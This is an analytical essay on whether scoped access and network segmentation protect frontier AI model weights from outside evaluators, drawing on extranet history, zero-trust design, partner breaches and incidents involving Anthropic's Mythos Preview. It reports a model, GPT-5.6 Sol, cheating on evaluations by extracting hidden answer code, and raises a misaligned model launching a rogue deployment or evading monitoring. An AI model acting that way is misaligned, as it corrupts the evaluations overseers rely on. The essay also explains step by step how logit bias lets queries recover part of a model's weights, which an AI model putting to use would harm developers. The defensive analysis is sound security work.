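# Scoped access for outside evaluators of frontier AI: does network segmentation protect model weights?

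## Extranets, outside evaluators and model weights

An extranet is a private network or service that a company opens to named outsiders, usually suppliers or customers, without giving them access to its whole internal network. Companies have run extranets since the 1990s. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, now have a similar problem with independent evaluators, who test the models for dangerous abilities and check what developers claim about their safety. The evaluators need access to a developer's systems to do this work, but the developer wants them to reach as little as possible once they are in.

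The standard approach is scoped access, which limits permission to named services, actions, people and dates. Segmentation supports this by dividing the developer's network into zones and allowing only listed connections between them. This works when the partner never has to enter the zone that holds the valuable asset. But some tests of AI models require access to the model's inner workings, which puts the weights, the file of numbers that makes up the model and the asset most worth stealing, within the evaluator's scope.

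### The carmakers' extranet

Electropedia's *extranet* (2010), an entry in the standard vocabulary of electrical engineering, defines an extranet as an intranet (a company's internal network) "extended to include access to or from selected external organizations", but not to the general public. Shirey (2007), in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, defines it more broadly as any network that carries application traffic between an organisation and its business partners. Neither definition specifies how much of a company's network a partner may access, so companies have to decide that themselves. The North American car industry is a good example of how they did so.

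The Automotive Network Exchange (ANX) linked carmakers with their suppliers. Chrysler, Ford and General Motors endorsed TCP/IP, the internet's protocols, as their common standard in 1995, according to Just Auto. ANX is usually dated to that year, but WardsAuto dates the idea for the network itself to 1996. A pilot with nine companies began in December 1997, and the first two paying subscribers, Dofasco and Taylor Steel, started exchanging data in September 1998, as the industry's trade association announced in The Auto Channel's *AIAG and Bellcore Announce the Production Launch of ANX Service* (1998).

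Before ANX, a large supplier needed at least one connection for each carmaker it served, plus separate connections for orders, design files and email. ANX replaced these with a single link. The project's manager said in The Auto Channel's *AIAG Facilitates IP Security Workshop* (1997) that companies could use ANX to extend their own networks to their trading partners over encrypted connections.

In the pilot, the three carmakers traded product engineering data with the suppliers Dana, Dofasco and UT Automotive, while the steel companies shared ordering systems and email with one another and with Dofasco. It is harder to establish what the partners could not reach, because ANX kept out the general public but did not decide what a supplier could reach inside Ford. Each company was responsible for its own risk assessment and security policy, as Just Auto's *Security considerations* explained,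 and could connect a single desktop machine or its entire network. A carmaker that connected only an ordering server kept everything else out of reach, but one that connected its whole network depended on its own internal barriers. The European counterpart, ENX, has run on a similar plan since 2000 and opens connections only between authorised partners.

Just Auto also distinguished between data that soon loses its value, such as a shipping notice, and data that needs protection for a long time, such as a design file. The same distinction applies to AI. Once a supplier had received a design file, no network control could take back that copy. The carmaker could accept this because the drawing of one part is a small share of what a car company knows.

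### What model weights are

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training starts with more or less random values and adjusts them repeatedly to improve the model's outputs. When a user sends a prompt, the computer turns the text into numbers and combines them with the weights, layer by layer. The intermediate results are called activations, and the last layer produces a probability for each possible next token (a word or a fragment of one).

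The weights file contains most of what a developer pays for in training. Anyone who copies it can run the model if they also have suitable hardware and the code to run it.

The file is large but not unmanageable. Take a model with one trillion weights, each stored in one byte:

1,000,000,000,000 weights × 1 byte = 1,000,000,000,000 bytes = 1 terabyte

At two bytes per weight, another common format, the same model fills two terabytes. Developers seldom publish the sizes of their closed models, so a trillion weights is a round number used for easy arithmetic. One terabyte fits on a portable drive, and a line that carries one gigabit per second moves it in 8,000 seconds, a little over two hours. But in ordinary use, a one-page answer from a model takes up only about three kilobytes, so a terabyte equals more than 300 million such answers.

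A developer cannot recall a stolen copy of a model's weights. Closing an account or changing a password affects only the developer's own servers, and the copy runs on someone else's. The copy also lacks the filters that the developer placed around the model to catch harmful requests. It keeps the refusals trained into the weights, but whoever holds it can weaken them with further training.

In February 2023, Meta gave approved outside researchers access to its language model LLaMA. The full model, including its weights, then appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that has no central server to shut down because downloaders pass pieces of each file to one another. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a study for the British defence think tank RUSI, class the episode as accidental exposure. That fits Meta's role,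 but someone still had to upload the files. Either way, the researchers had legitimate access, and its scope included the whole model.

### Who the evaluators are and what they test

The field of outside evaluators is small, and most of them specialise. METR, a nonprofit, is best known for measuring time horizons, meaning how long a task can take a skilled person before a model usually fails at it. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. Its *Scheming research* describes a July 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage, which compared the model with earlier OpenAI models and pre-release versions. Irregular concentrates on cybersecurity, and SecureBio on whether models could help someone cause a biological catastrophe. Transluce studies model behaviour and builds tools for doing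 so. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its current work for OpenAI, which checks how well the company's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well on a task without doing what the task was for).

Two government bodies do similar work. Hurel and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. Since 2025, its mandate has focused on national security.

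The tests come in a few kinds. Capability tests check whether a model could enable large-scale harm, for instance by helping with a biological weapon or automating a cyberattack. Propensity tests examine what the model tends to do, such as deceive its users, rather than what it is able to do. In safeguard tests, the evaluator attacks the model's protections to see if they hold. In uplift studies, people attempt a harmful task with a model's help so that researchers can measure how much it helps. A single release may call for several of these. For GPT-5, OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* lists outside assessments of long autonomous work, scheming and deception, the planning of laboratory experiments, and offensive hacking.

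The access an evaluator needs depends on the job. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, distinguishes among evaluators who confirm a developer's own tests, those who apply their own methods, and those who add expertise the developer lacks. A reviewer who checks whether the evidence supports a safety claim may need only documents. Someone who wants to rerun the tests needs the model, or one nearly identical to it, and the exact prompts and scoring rules. Access to the weights matters when an evaluator's own methods have to examine the model's internals.

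### Three levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three access levels, AL1 to AL3, to give developers and evaluators a common language. Each level specifies how deeply evaluators can access the model, how much background information they receive and how long they have.

At AL1, black-box access, the evaluator sends inputs to the model and sees its outputs. The model can be a special version, such as a "helpful-only" one that the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests. An evaluator can use it to test the model's knowledge of a dangerous pathogen, which the public version might refuse to discuss.

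AL2, or grey-box access, adds some internal signals and controls, such as log-probabilities. These are the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigned to the tokens of its output. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in a thousand tries. An evaluator who sees only outputs needs about 3,000 tries to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing that answer at least once. If the evaluator can obtain the log-probability of every token in the answer, they can add them up to get the log-probability of the whole answer directly.

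AL3 is white-box access. The evaluator can work with the model's activations and gradients (a gradient measures how much a small change in one number would change the result) and can retrain the model towards a goal the evaluator chooses. For example, an evaluator might record activations while the model answers questions truthfully and untruthfully, then look for a pattern that separates the two. Charnock and colleagues expect AL3 to give the most accurate assessments, but they wrote in January 2026 that no outside evaluator had yet piloted white-box access on a closed model.

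Evaluators have had too little time as well as too little depth of access. All three levels call for at least 20 business days, but Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

AL3 is ambiguous in a way that matters a good deal for security. Charnock and colleagues include activations, gradients, retraining and full access to the safety filters, but not a copy of the weights. They note that an evaluator can use some white-box tools through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Hurel and colleagues borrow the same three labels but include reading the weights themselves in AL3. An evaluator who can read all the weights can copy them, whereas stealing them is harder for one who can only run computations on them and receive the results. How much harder depends on what the results contain.

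### The question and three threats

An extranet protects whatever is outside the partner's scope of access. At AL1 that is enough to keep the weights away from an evaluator's account, because the evaluator only sends prompts and receives text, while the weights stay in a zone the account cannot enter. At AL3 the evaluator's work requires access to the weights, so separating the evaluator's zone from the rest of the company's network no longer keeps the evaluator away from what most needs protection. The weights then need some other safeguard.

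Whether network segmentation protects model weights depends on whom or what the developer is worried about. Hurel and colleagues distinguish deliberate exploitation by people, unintended compromise, and misbehaviour by the model. This is a sensible way to sort causes, but for choosing defences it helps to sort threats slightly differently, by who is operating the computer.

A dishonest evaluator has a valid account and a legitimate reason to use it, so identity checks won't stop them. Scoped access still limits the damage by restricting the evaluator to what the job requires, but it does little to protect the weights if the job requires a readable copy. The developer has to rely on vetting, contracts and, above all, controls on what data can leave.

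An intruder may instead take over the account or laptop of an honest evaluator. The intruder starts with the evaluator's access and then tries to pivot, using the compromised account or machine to reach others. Segmentation is designed to limit this. Expiry dates also help, because an intruder could use an account that stays open after the work has ended. The same protections apply when an evaluator's honest mistake lets an intruder in. But if the evaluator's scope already includes the weights, the intruder can reach them without pivoting.

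How likely either of these is remains a matter of judgement. Charnock and colleagues think leaks by evaluators are unlikely and consider AL2 "clearly within reach" with existing safeguards. Hurel and colleagues are warier, and point out that even access which looks low-risk can be a step towards something worse. Neither view is based on a count of incidents. The RUSI study, which Google supported, draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, and says that some of the threats are hypothetical and that its real-world examples do not necessarily come from evaluations. The caution about stolen credentials still seems well founded, because it draws on long experience in ordinary network security and needs no assumptions about AI.

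The model being tested is a different kind of threat. Many evaluations let a model act as an agent, running code, opening files and using a network over many steps. It may take actions that nobody asked for, with whatever permissions the test environment has. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the example of a misaligned model that starts a rogue deployment inside an AI company. This worry is no longer purely theoretical. METR has investigated how AI agents behaved in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data. Apollo Research adds that the incident arose long before the stage at which outsiders have usually tested a finished model.

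Hurel and colleagues mostly leave this threat aside because their study is about human agency. The threat does not fit an extranet well, because extranets are designed on the assumption that the danger comes in with the partner. A model under test is already inside the network, and the machines that run it have to hold its weights in memory.

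## How scoped access confines a partner, and how intruders pivot past it

An outside evaluator's prompt passes through several machines before a model answers it, and most of them let the developer refuse it. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, divides this path into parts that most modern access systems have in some form.

### One request, from login to expiry

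Ines, a hypothetical evaluator, works for a firm that has four weeks of black-box access to an unreleased model. Her laptop first contacts a gateway, a machine that stands between outsiders and the service they want and passes on only approved connections. The gateway sends her request to a policy engine, the program that decides whether to approve it by applying the developer's access rules.

The policy engine first checks identity. Ines has entered a password and touched a hardware key, so a thief with only the password would be blocked. Her laptop must also pass a check, for instance for current security fixes, since Rose and colleagues do not accept a user's credentials as proof that the device is sound. The engine then compares the request with the rules for her account, which might let her send prompts to one model, from one country, until 30 June. If she tried to copy a file from the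 same server, the engine would refuse because her rules do not allow it. It logs both approvals and refusals.

Once the engine approves, the policy administrator, a companion program, issues a credential that works only for this session and tells the gateway to open the connection. Ines's prompt goes to an inference service, which queues prompts for the machines that hold the model in memory. Those machines sit behind a segment boundary, where a firewall accepts prompts from the inference service and blocks anything that comes directly from the gateway.

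So even at the lowest level of access, a chain of programs connects the evaluator to the weights, because the model could not answer otherwise. The weights stay in place because each program accepts one narrow kind of message and returns another, and none has a function for sending the weights file. Segmentation restricts what can pass through this connection, but a flaw in one of the programs can let more through.

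The gateway and the services behind it log who connected, when, and how much data moved. The policy engine can use these logs to compare an account's behaviour with its past and cut off a session that looks wrong. This check works poorly for evaluators because their job is to send a model thousands of hostile prompts, often from a script that runs overnight, and an attacker's traffic looks much the same. A developer will probably have to loosen the alarms for evaluators' accounts, and the looser alarms will also apply to an intruder who steals one of those accounts.

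The session ends when the work finishes, a time limit passes or an alarm goes off. Ines's account should close on 30 June as well. Hurel and colleagues list seven categories of risk, including credential compromise and access that lasts longer than needed, and each of these two makes the other worse. Ines might notice a stranger using her account during the test, but she has no reason to look at it in September.

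### VPNs, partner zones and per-request checks

Many companies give partners access by a simpler route, a virtual private network (VPN), which is an encrypted tunnel across the internet that lets a distant computer act as if it were plugged into the company's own network. A company can limit which machines a VPN can reach, but a broadly configured VPN checks the user only at login and then lets the user's laptop try to connect to any machine inside. Rose and colleagues compare such a network to an airport, where passengers clear security once and then move around the terminal, all equally trusted. They name unauthorised lateral movement, another term for the pivot, as one of the biggest challenges for US federal agencies, which have traditionally built their networks this way.

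A separate partner zone is a clear improvement. The company puts the services that outsiders need in their own network segment and places a firewall between it and everything else. A carmaker that connected only its ordering server to ANX had a small version of this. But machines inside a zone often trust one another, so an intruder who enters through one partner can attack the servers that other partners use. Firewall rules also tend to filter by address, so a rule that lets a partner's office reach server 12 lets everyone in that office reach it, including an intruder.

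A zero trust design does not grant access just because a user is already inside the network. It authorises each session separately, and permission to use one resource does not carry over to another. Rose and colleagues want each gateway as close as possible to the resource it guards, so that the trusted area behind it is small. The name slightly overstates the design, since everyone still has to trust the policy engine and the identity records it uses. The checks can also be looser than "per request" suggests, because their guide allows the system to rely on an evaluation of the user made "sometime recently".

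In the tightest arrangement, each resource has its own gateway and each laptop runs company software that reports on the laptop's condition. An evaluator who tests several developers' models may not want one developer's monitoring software on that machine. A web portal needs nothing installed on the laptop, and Rose and colleagues consider it more flexible for work between organisations. However, the company sees the laptop only while it is connected and cannot tell what happened to it between connections. A company can also put one gateway in front of a group of resources. This suits old systems, but the gateway may not protect each resource individually, and users may see resources they have no permission to open.

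Rose and colleagues expect most organisations to run old and new designs side by side. NIST has since worked with 24 collaborators to build 19 example systems from commercial technology, for partners as well as staff, so companies can make the parts work together. It is less clear how well these systems would hold up against a determined intruder, and Rose and colleagues listed attackers' response to zero trust among the subjects that still needed research.

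### The network as a graph

Security engineers often draw a network as a graph in which each point is an account or a machine. An arrow from A to B means that someone who controls A can try to take control of B. An intruder who controls one point can attack the points its arrows lead to, then continue from any they capture. Pivoting means following a path through this graph. The intruder is usually a person, but a model being tested could follow the same arrows if it had left its environment.

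Suppose a company has 2,000 machines and no internal barriers. Every machine can contact the 1,999 others:

2,000 × 1,999 = 3,998,000 arrows

The company then divides the network into 20 zones of 100 machines and blocks all traffic between zones, so that each machine can contact only 99 others:

20 × 100 × 99 = 198,000 arrows

Segmentation has removed 95 per cent of the arrows, and an intruder who lands in one zone can take over 100 machines at most.

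No company can work like that, because the inference service has to reach the machines that run the model, and the backup server has to reach nearly everything. If the company allows just 20 connections between zones, one from each zone to the next in a ring, there are 198,020 arrows. That is still a 95 per cent reduction, but a path once again leads from every machine to every other. The share of connections a company has closed is therefore a poor measure of its safety. Safety depends much more on whether any path leads from the partner's account to the weights, and on how hard each step of that path is.

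Network diagrams tend to omit paths that run through accounts. Suppose an administrator logs in to the gateway once a month to install updates. The login can leave behind a session token, which a program can present in place of a password. An intruder who controls the gateway can copy the token and act as the administrator. If the same administrator manages the machines that store the weights, the intruder can go from the partner's account to the gateway, then to the administrator's account, and then to the weights. The firewall does not block the last step because its rules allow the administrator to make that connection.

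### One chance in ten thousand

Some invented numbers show why layers of defence look so good on paper. Suppose that a partner's account has a 10 per cent chance of compromise in a given year. An intruder who has the account has a 2 per cent chance of escaping the gateway into the internal network. An intruder who has escaped the gateway has a 5 per cent chance of reaching the weight store, the machines that keep the weight files. The chance of all three is:

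0.10 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.0001

That is a one in 10,000 chance per year. The calculation applies only if the weights lie outside the partner's scope. In the LLaMA case, approved researchers could download the weights, so there was no gateway left to get past.

The risk rises with the number of partners. If a developer has 20 partner accounts at the same odds, and compromises are independent, the chance that an intruder takes over at least one in a year is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. The chance that somebody reaches the weights is still at most 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 per cent. A developer with many partners should expect an account to be compromised now and then, and judge its defences by how well they stop the later steps of an attack.

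Multiplying the probabilities of passing each barrier is valid if each one is estimated for an intruder who has already passed the barrier before it. But people multiply results from separate tests, with one team testing the gateway and another testing the weight store. This treats the barriers as independent, assuming that whatever broke one would have no bearing on the others.

Often they share a foundation. The partner's login, the gateway and the weight store may all rely on one identity system, the records of who everyone is and what they may open. An intruder who takes over that system does not have to break three barriers in turn. They can create a login, approve their own request and sign in to the weight store as someone with every right to be there. Suppose this has only a 0.5 per cent chance of happening in a year, and that an intruder who manages it reaches the weights 40 per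 cent of the time:

0.005 × 0.40 = 0.002

That is 0.2 per cent. Added to the original chain, it brings the yearly risk to about 0.21 per cent, 21 times the first estimate. It also makes the identity system more worth fixing than the gateway. Halving the risk to the identity system would cut the total to 0.11 per cent, while making the gateway twice as hard to escape would cut it only to 0.205 per cent.

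One administrator with rights over everything has the same effect, even without malice. Rose and colleagues warn that people who can change the policy engine's rules may do damage by mistake, and that a compromised policy administrator could grant access that the rules forbid. They recommend that companies log every change and open it to audit. Auditing helps a company find out what went wrong, but probably does less to prevent it. A developer could go further and give the weight store its own identity system and administrators, which would require more staff and more logins.

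Separate accounts for every partner's staff soon become hard to manage, so Rose and colleagues suggest federated identity, in which each organisation trusts the other to verify the identities of its own staff. This saves a lot of work but adds another shared dependency, because anyone who takes over the evaluator's identity system can log in to the developer's gateway as any of the evaluator's approved staff.

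The 10 per cent estimate for the first step in the chain also depends on the scope of the evaluator's access. A stolen account keeps its permissions even under zero trust, so Rose and colleagues expect attackers to target the accounts with the most useful permissions. Wider scope makes an evaluator's account a better target, so a developer that widens it should raise its estimate for the first step as well as the later ones.

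### Target and Salesloft Drift

Many data breaches now involve a supplier or partner. In the 2026 edition of Verizon's yearly breach study, a third party had some part in 48 per cent of confirmed breaches, up from 30 per cent a year earlier, according to Expert Insights' *Supply Chain Breaches Surge 60% To Hit Half Of All Incidents* (2026). The share had already doubled the year before.

The figure measures the share of breaches that involved a third party, so it cannot replace the invented 10 per cent, which is the share of partner accounts that intruders take over. It also covers more than stolen partner logins, since Verizon has in the past counted flaws in suppliers' software too. The edition uses data from 2025, as Verizon (2026) notes, so it predates the latest AI models. Verizon also found that 31 per cent of breaches began with an attacker exploiting a software flaw, which put flaws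 ahead of stolen credentials for the first time in the study's 19 years. A gateway is software that faces the internet, so an intruder who finds a flaw in it can bypass the partner's account, a route that the chain above omits.

The best-known pivot from a contractor's account happened at Target, the US retailer, in 2013. Intruders stole the credentials of Fazio Mechanical Services, a refrigeration and heating contractor that had a connection to Target for billing, contracts and project management. They reached the payment systems and installed software on the tills that copied customers' card details. They took about 40 million card numbers, along with contact details for up to 70 million people. Public accounts don't fully explain how the intruders got from the contractor's login to the tills, but a route existed even though Fazio's billing work didn't require one.

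Better segmentation might well have stopped the Target breach. Rose and colleagues use the example of outside firms that maintain heating and lighting, and would give their technicians internet access while hiding the company's own systems from them. Target's contractor needed slightly more access because it had to send bills. If a gateway had let the contractor's account open only the billing service, the intruders would have seen only some invoices, unless they could compromise the billing service itself.

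The Salesloft Drift breach is a harder case for segmentation. Drift was a chat tool that companies put on their websites to talk to potential buyers. Many of them connected it to Salesforce, where they stored customer records, by giving Drift a token with permission to read those records. In August 2025 intruders used tokens stolen from Drift to export data from the Salesforce accounts of hundreds of companies. They did not have to enter any of those companies' networks, because the data was stored at Salesforce and the tokens were valid.

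Expert Insights reports that Verizon's study treats the episode as a textbook case. Drift could reach the customer records without passing through the victims' own networks, so their internal firewalls had nothing to block. Tokens with narrower permissions and shorter lifetimes would have helped, as would a rule that they worked only from Drift's own IP addresses. A company can apply these limits on scope to a connection that it cannot segment.

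### Claude Mythos Preview and the contractor's access

Anthropic had a similar problem with a contractor in April 2026. It announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and withheld it from general release because of its hacking abilities, The Next Web reported. Anthropic let only about 40 companies use the model, to strengthen their own defences. On the day of the announcement, a handful of people in a private Discord group also gained access.

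*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays Bloomberg's account of how the group reached the model. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor and had access through that job. The group then guessed where the model was located, using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes the employer as a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. If that is right, the group got in through an evaluator's account, although the reports do not identify the firm or the kind of evaluation it did.

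If a correct guess was enough to open the model, the system had hidden the model from the contractor's account without forbidding the account to use it. Rose and colleagues describe a similar weakness when one gateway guards a group of resources, but here the users could apparently open what they found as well as see it. A policy engine that checked every session against a list of permitted models would have refused them even if they guessed correctly. The press reports don't give enough detail to tell whether Anthropic's contractor environment worked this way.

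Tom's Hardware reports that intruders had breached Mercor through LiteLLM, software for connecting to AI models, and that LiteLLM's own problems allegedly originated with another supplier. It concludes that Anthropic was breached because Mercor was. That overstates what Bloomberg reported, since the Mercor material helped with the guess but entry came through the contractor's access. Still, Anthropic could hardly have included LiteLLM in a diagram of its partner connections.

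The group used the model regularly for about two weeks, though not for hacking, and showed screenshots and a live demonstration to Bloomberg. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no sign of activity beyond that vendor. Cal-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's state cybersecurity centre, says Anthropic has since revoked the access.

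David Lindner, a security chief at the software firm Contrast Security, was not surprised. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people across the 40 companies probably had access, which made a leak close to inevitable. The reasoning is the same as with the 20 partner accounts, but at a much larger scale. Anthropic had other lapses that spring. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary on security at AI companies, lists a misconfigured content system that revealed Mythos Preview's existence in March and the accidental exposure of source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

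People can do harm with a model like this one just by using it. The forum's members had access to a capable hacking tool without the weights, and segmenting the network around the weights would not have cut off that access.

### Cathedral's twelve hours

Six months later, Cathedral, a cybersecurity startup that focuses on military uses, told Anthropic that the startup's AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal systems by exploiting flaws in third-party business software. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) draws on the Washington Post, which had seen a draft of Cathedral's report. According to the draft, the agents needed less than 12 hours to find paths to meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages.

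Anthropic confirmed the researchers had reached a "limited set" of its sales, human resources and IT systems, including business contacts and some basic account records. It said they had not reached model weights, source code or users' conversations. It said Cathedral had first spent several days attacking Anthropic's own software without success.

If so, the attackers lost several days on one route and then got in by another in half a day. Rose and colleagues point out that companies often cannot install their own gateways in software that someone else runs, and have to control it mainly through users' identities. Alex Stamos, the security chief at the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft for the Post. According to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese report on the same story, he thought the researchers had found a significant problem. He said that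 third-party applications connected to company systems are a difficulty for everyone, but that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

凤凰网 reports that Anthropic's monitoring had flagged part of the activity before Cathedral came forward, and that the company cut off the access the same day. Anthropic then disabled the affected software until the suppliers confirmed they had fixed it, and found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws.

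Both companies have reasons to slant their accounts. Cathedral sells protection against this sort of attack, and one of its founders, Gavin Kliger, reportedly played a part in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the national security implications and of breaking the rules of Anthropic's bug bounty programme by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to an absolute minimum. If the disclosure was incomplete, as Anthropic says, Anthropic's statement about what the agents did not access must rest mainly on its own logs.

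The material the agents did reach could still be useful to a thief. According to 凤凰网, the Slack messages included discussions of advanced AI models. IT records and staff chats can also show who administers which system and what the machines are called, and they sometimes contain pasted passwords. Rose and colleagues tell companies to guard network diagrams and configuration files for this reason. The Discord group had already shown in April that a little leaked knowledge of Anthropic's habits could help an intruder a great deal.

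### Why the missing theft proves little

Nobody has reported stolen weights in either case. Segmentation may have held, and Anthropic's finding that the April activity stayed within one vendor's environment is consistent with that.

But neither group appears to have tried to take the weights, so we can learn little from these incidents about how well segmentation protects them. The Discord users wanted to use a model, and they could. Cathedral wanted to show that it could get in, and says it held back once it had.

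Some invented numbers show how little. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the barriers around Anthropic's weights are strong or weak. With strong barriers, there is a 99 per cent chance that two intrusions like these end without a theft of weights. With weak barriers the chance is still 95 per cent, because the intruders were after something else. Bayes' rule gives the new probability that the barriers are strong:

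(0.5 × 0.99) ÷ (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.51

The two cases have moved the estimate from 50 to 51 per cent.

They are also a skewed sample because both were disclosed. A source showed Bloomberg the access to Mythos Preview, and Cathedral reported its own break-in, but a foreign intelligence service that had copied a set of weights would keep quiet about it. Lindner told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random online forum could get in, China already had. He offered no evidence for this, but there is no better support for inferring that weights are safe because no one has announced a theft.

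A deliberate attempt to reach the weights would provide much stronger evidence. Suppose a developer gave a skilled team a working partner account and a month to reach the weight store, and the team failed. The chance of that failure might be 99 per cent if the barriers were strong and perhaps 40 per cent if they were weak. The same calculation would raise the estimated probability that the barriers are strong from 50 to 71 per cent.

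## Testing through a query interface, and what the interface leaks

In AI, the closest equivalent to a supplier's extranet login is an evaluator's account on an API (application programming interface), a channel through which one program sends requests to another. The evaluator can query a model while its weights stay in another network zone, just as a supplier can place an order without opening the carmaker's database. But the model computes every answer from its weights, so the answers reveal some information about them.

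### METR's access to GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to a limited set of trusted organisations on 26 June 2026. For its review, METR received API access to the final checkpoint (a saved state of the weights), a "railfree" version, and the raw chain of thought, which is the working text that a model writes before its answer. METR did not need a copy of the weights for any of this. OpenAI also supplied a setup guide for Codex, the software through which the model uses tools, and updated answers to METR's questionnaire about risk.

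SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* defines a railfree model as a helpful-only model with no filters around it. SecureBio tested the launch and railfree versions on a task that asks for genetic sequences that can slip past the screening at companies that sell synthetic DNA. The launch version refused outright. The railfree version reliably found a known method, though one inconvenient for a criminal, and scored higher than any model SecureBio had tested. A developer can therefore make an API account much more informative by changing the model behind it, without changing the network.

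The answers also have to show how the model reached its result. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's time horizon is about 11.3 hours if METR counts such attempts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes. METR considers neither number a robust measurement.

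The contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential and require evaluators to submit publications for approval. METR says that OpenAI's review did not change METR's conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on private information. METR also says that checking whether a future model has learned to evade monitoring would require deeper access than an API provides.

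### How scores reveal a matrix

Segmentation blocks connections that the developer has not listed. The connection for prompts and answers is listed, and a firewall cannot measure how much an answer reveals, which depends on what the API returns. A token of English text takes up about four bytes. If the API also returned the model's score for every token in a 100,000-token vocabulary, at four bytes per score, each output token would come with 400,000 bytes of scores.

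Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, showed that such scores can give away part of the weights. In its last step, a language model has reduced the prompt to a list of numbers called the hidden vector. The length of this list, the hidden dimension, is a measure of the model's width. The model multiplies the vector by a fixed matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary:

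scores = matrix × hidden vector

The model then converts the scores into probabilities. The matrix is part of the weights and is the same for every prompt. It also has far more rows than columns. In the LLaMA models, for example, it has 32,000 rows, one for each token in the vocabulary, and between 4,096 and 8,192 columns, depending on the model's hidden dimension.

A tiny model shows why this matters. Suppose it has four tokens, a hidden dimension of two, and a matrix with the rows (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1). Three prompts produce these results:

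| Prompt | Hidden vector | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | (1, 2, 3, 0) |
| B | (3, 1) | (3, 1, 4, 5) |
| C | (2, 2) | (2, 2, 4, 2) |

An outsider who sees only the scores can work out that C is a mixture of A and B:

0.8 × (1, 2, 3, 0) + 0.4 × (3, 1, 4, 5) = (2, 2, 4, 2)

The scores for any further prompt will also be a mixture of A and B, because the matrix has only two columns to combine. The rank is the number of lists that are not mixtures of the others. Here it stops rising at two, which reveals the hidden dimension.

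The same method works on full-sized models, although small rounding errors keep any list from being an exact mixture of the others. Carlini and colleagues measured how much each new direction added to the collected scores and looked for a sudden drop. On Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a hidden dimension of 2,048, the drop came at 2,047.

Commercial APIs did not return every score, and typically gave probabilities for only the few most likely tokens. But many let customers raise the scores of chosen tokens through a setting called logit bias, which developers use to steer a model's wording. The researchers could recover all the scores by using this setting to push four tokens at a time into the top five, alongside one reference token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each complete list of scores takes 25,000 queries.

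### What Carlini and colleagues recovered

OpenAI gave permission for the attack on five of its models and confirmed that the recovered sizes were correct.

| OpenAI model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of the final matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
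| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The team extracted the matrix only from ada and babbage, and deleted the data afterwards. It withheld the sizes of the two larger models at OpenAI's request. This secrecy did not help much, because Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta independently found the same weakness and published an estimate of about 4,096 for gpt-3.5-turbo in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024).

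The stolen part is small. LLaMA 65B, one of the open models on which Carlini and colleagues tested their method, has about 65 billion weights. Its final matrix contains:

32,000 × 8,192 = 262,144,000 weights

That is about 0.4 per cent of the model. An outsider cannot recover even this part exactly. If someone doubled every number in the matrix and halved every hidden vector, the scores would stay the same, so the outsider could not tell the two versions apart. Many other, more complicated changes cancel out in the same way. The many layers before the final matrix do more than multiply and add, and in 2024 Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover them.

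After the researchers warned them, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Hiding the probabilities would not have been enough, because the researchers could still recover accurate scores with logit bias alone, at 3.7 queries per score instead of 0.25. Removing logit bias stops these attacks but takes away a tool that some customers use. A milder option is to forbid requests that combine logit bias with probabilities, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive. OpenAI had already banned a similar combination of settings in 2023.

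This attack is now useful mainly as a warning about interface design. The researchers saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer, and asked whether such attacks were any worse than what a rival can already do with the model's ordinary answers.

### Distillation copies behaviour

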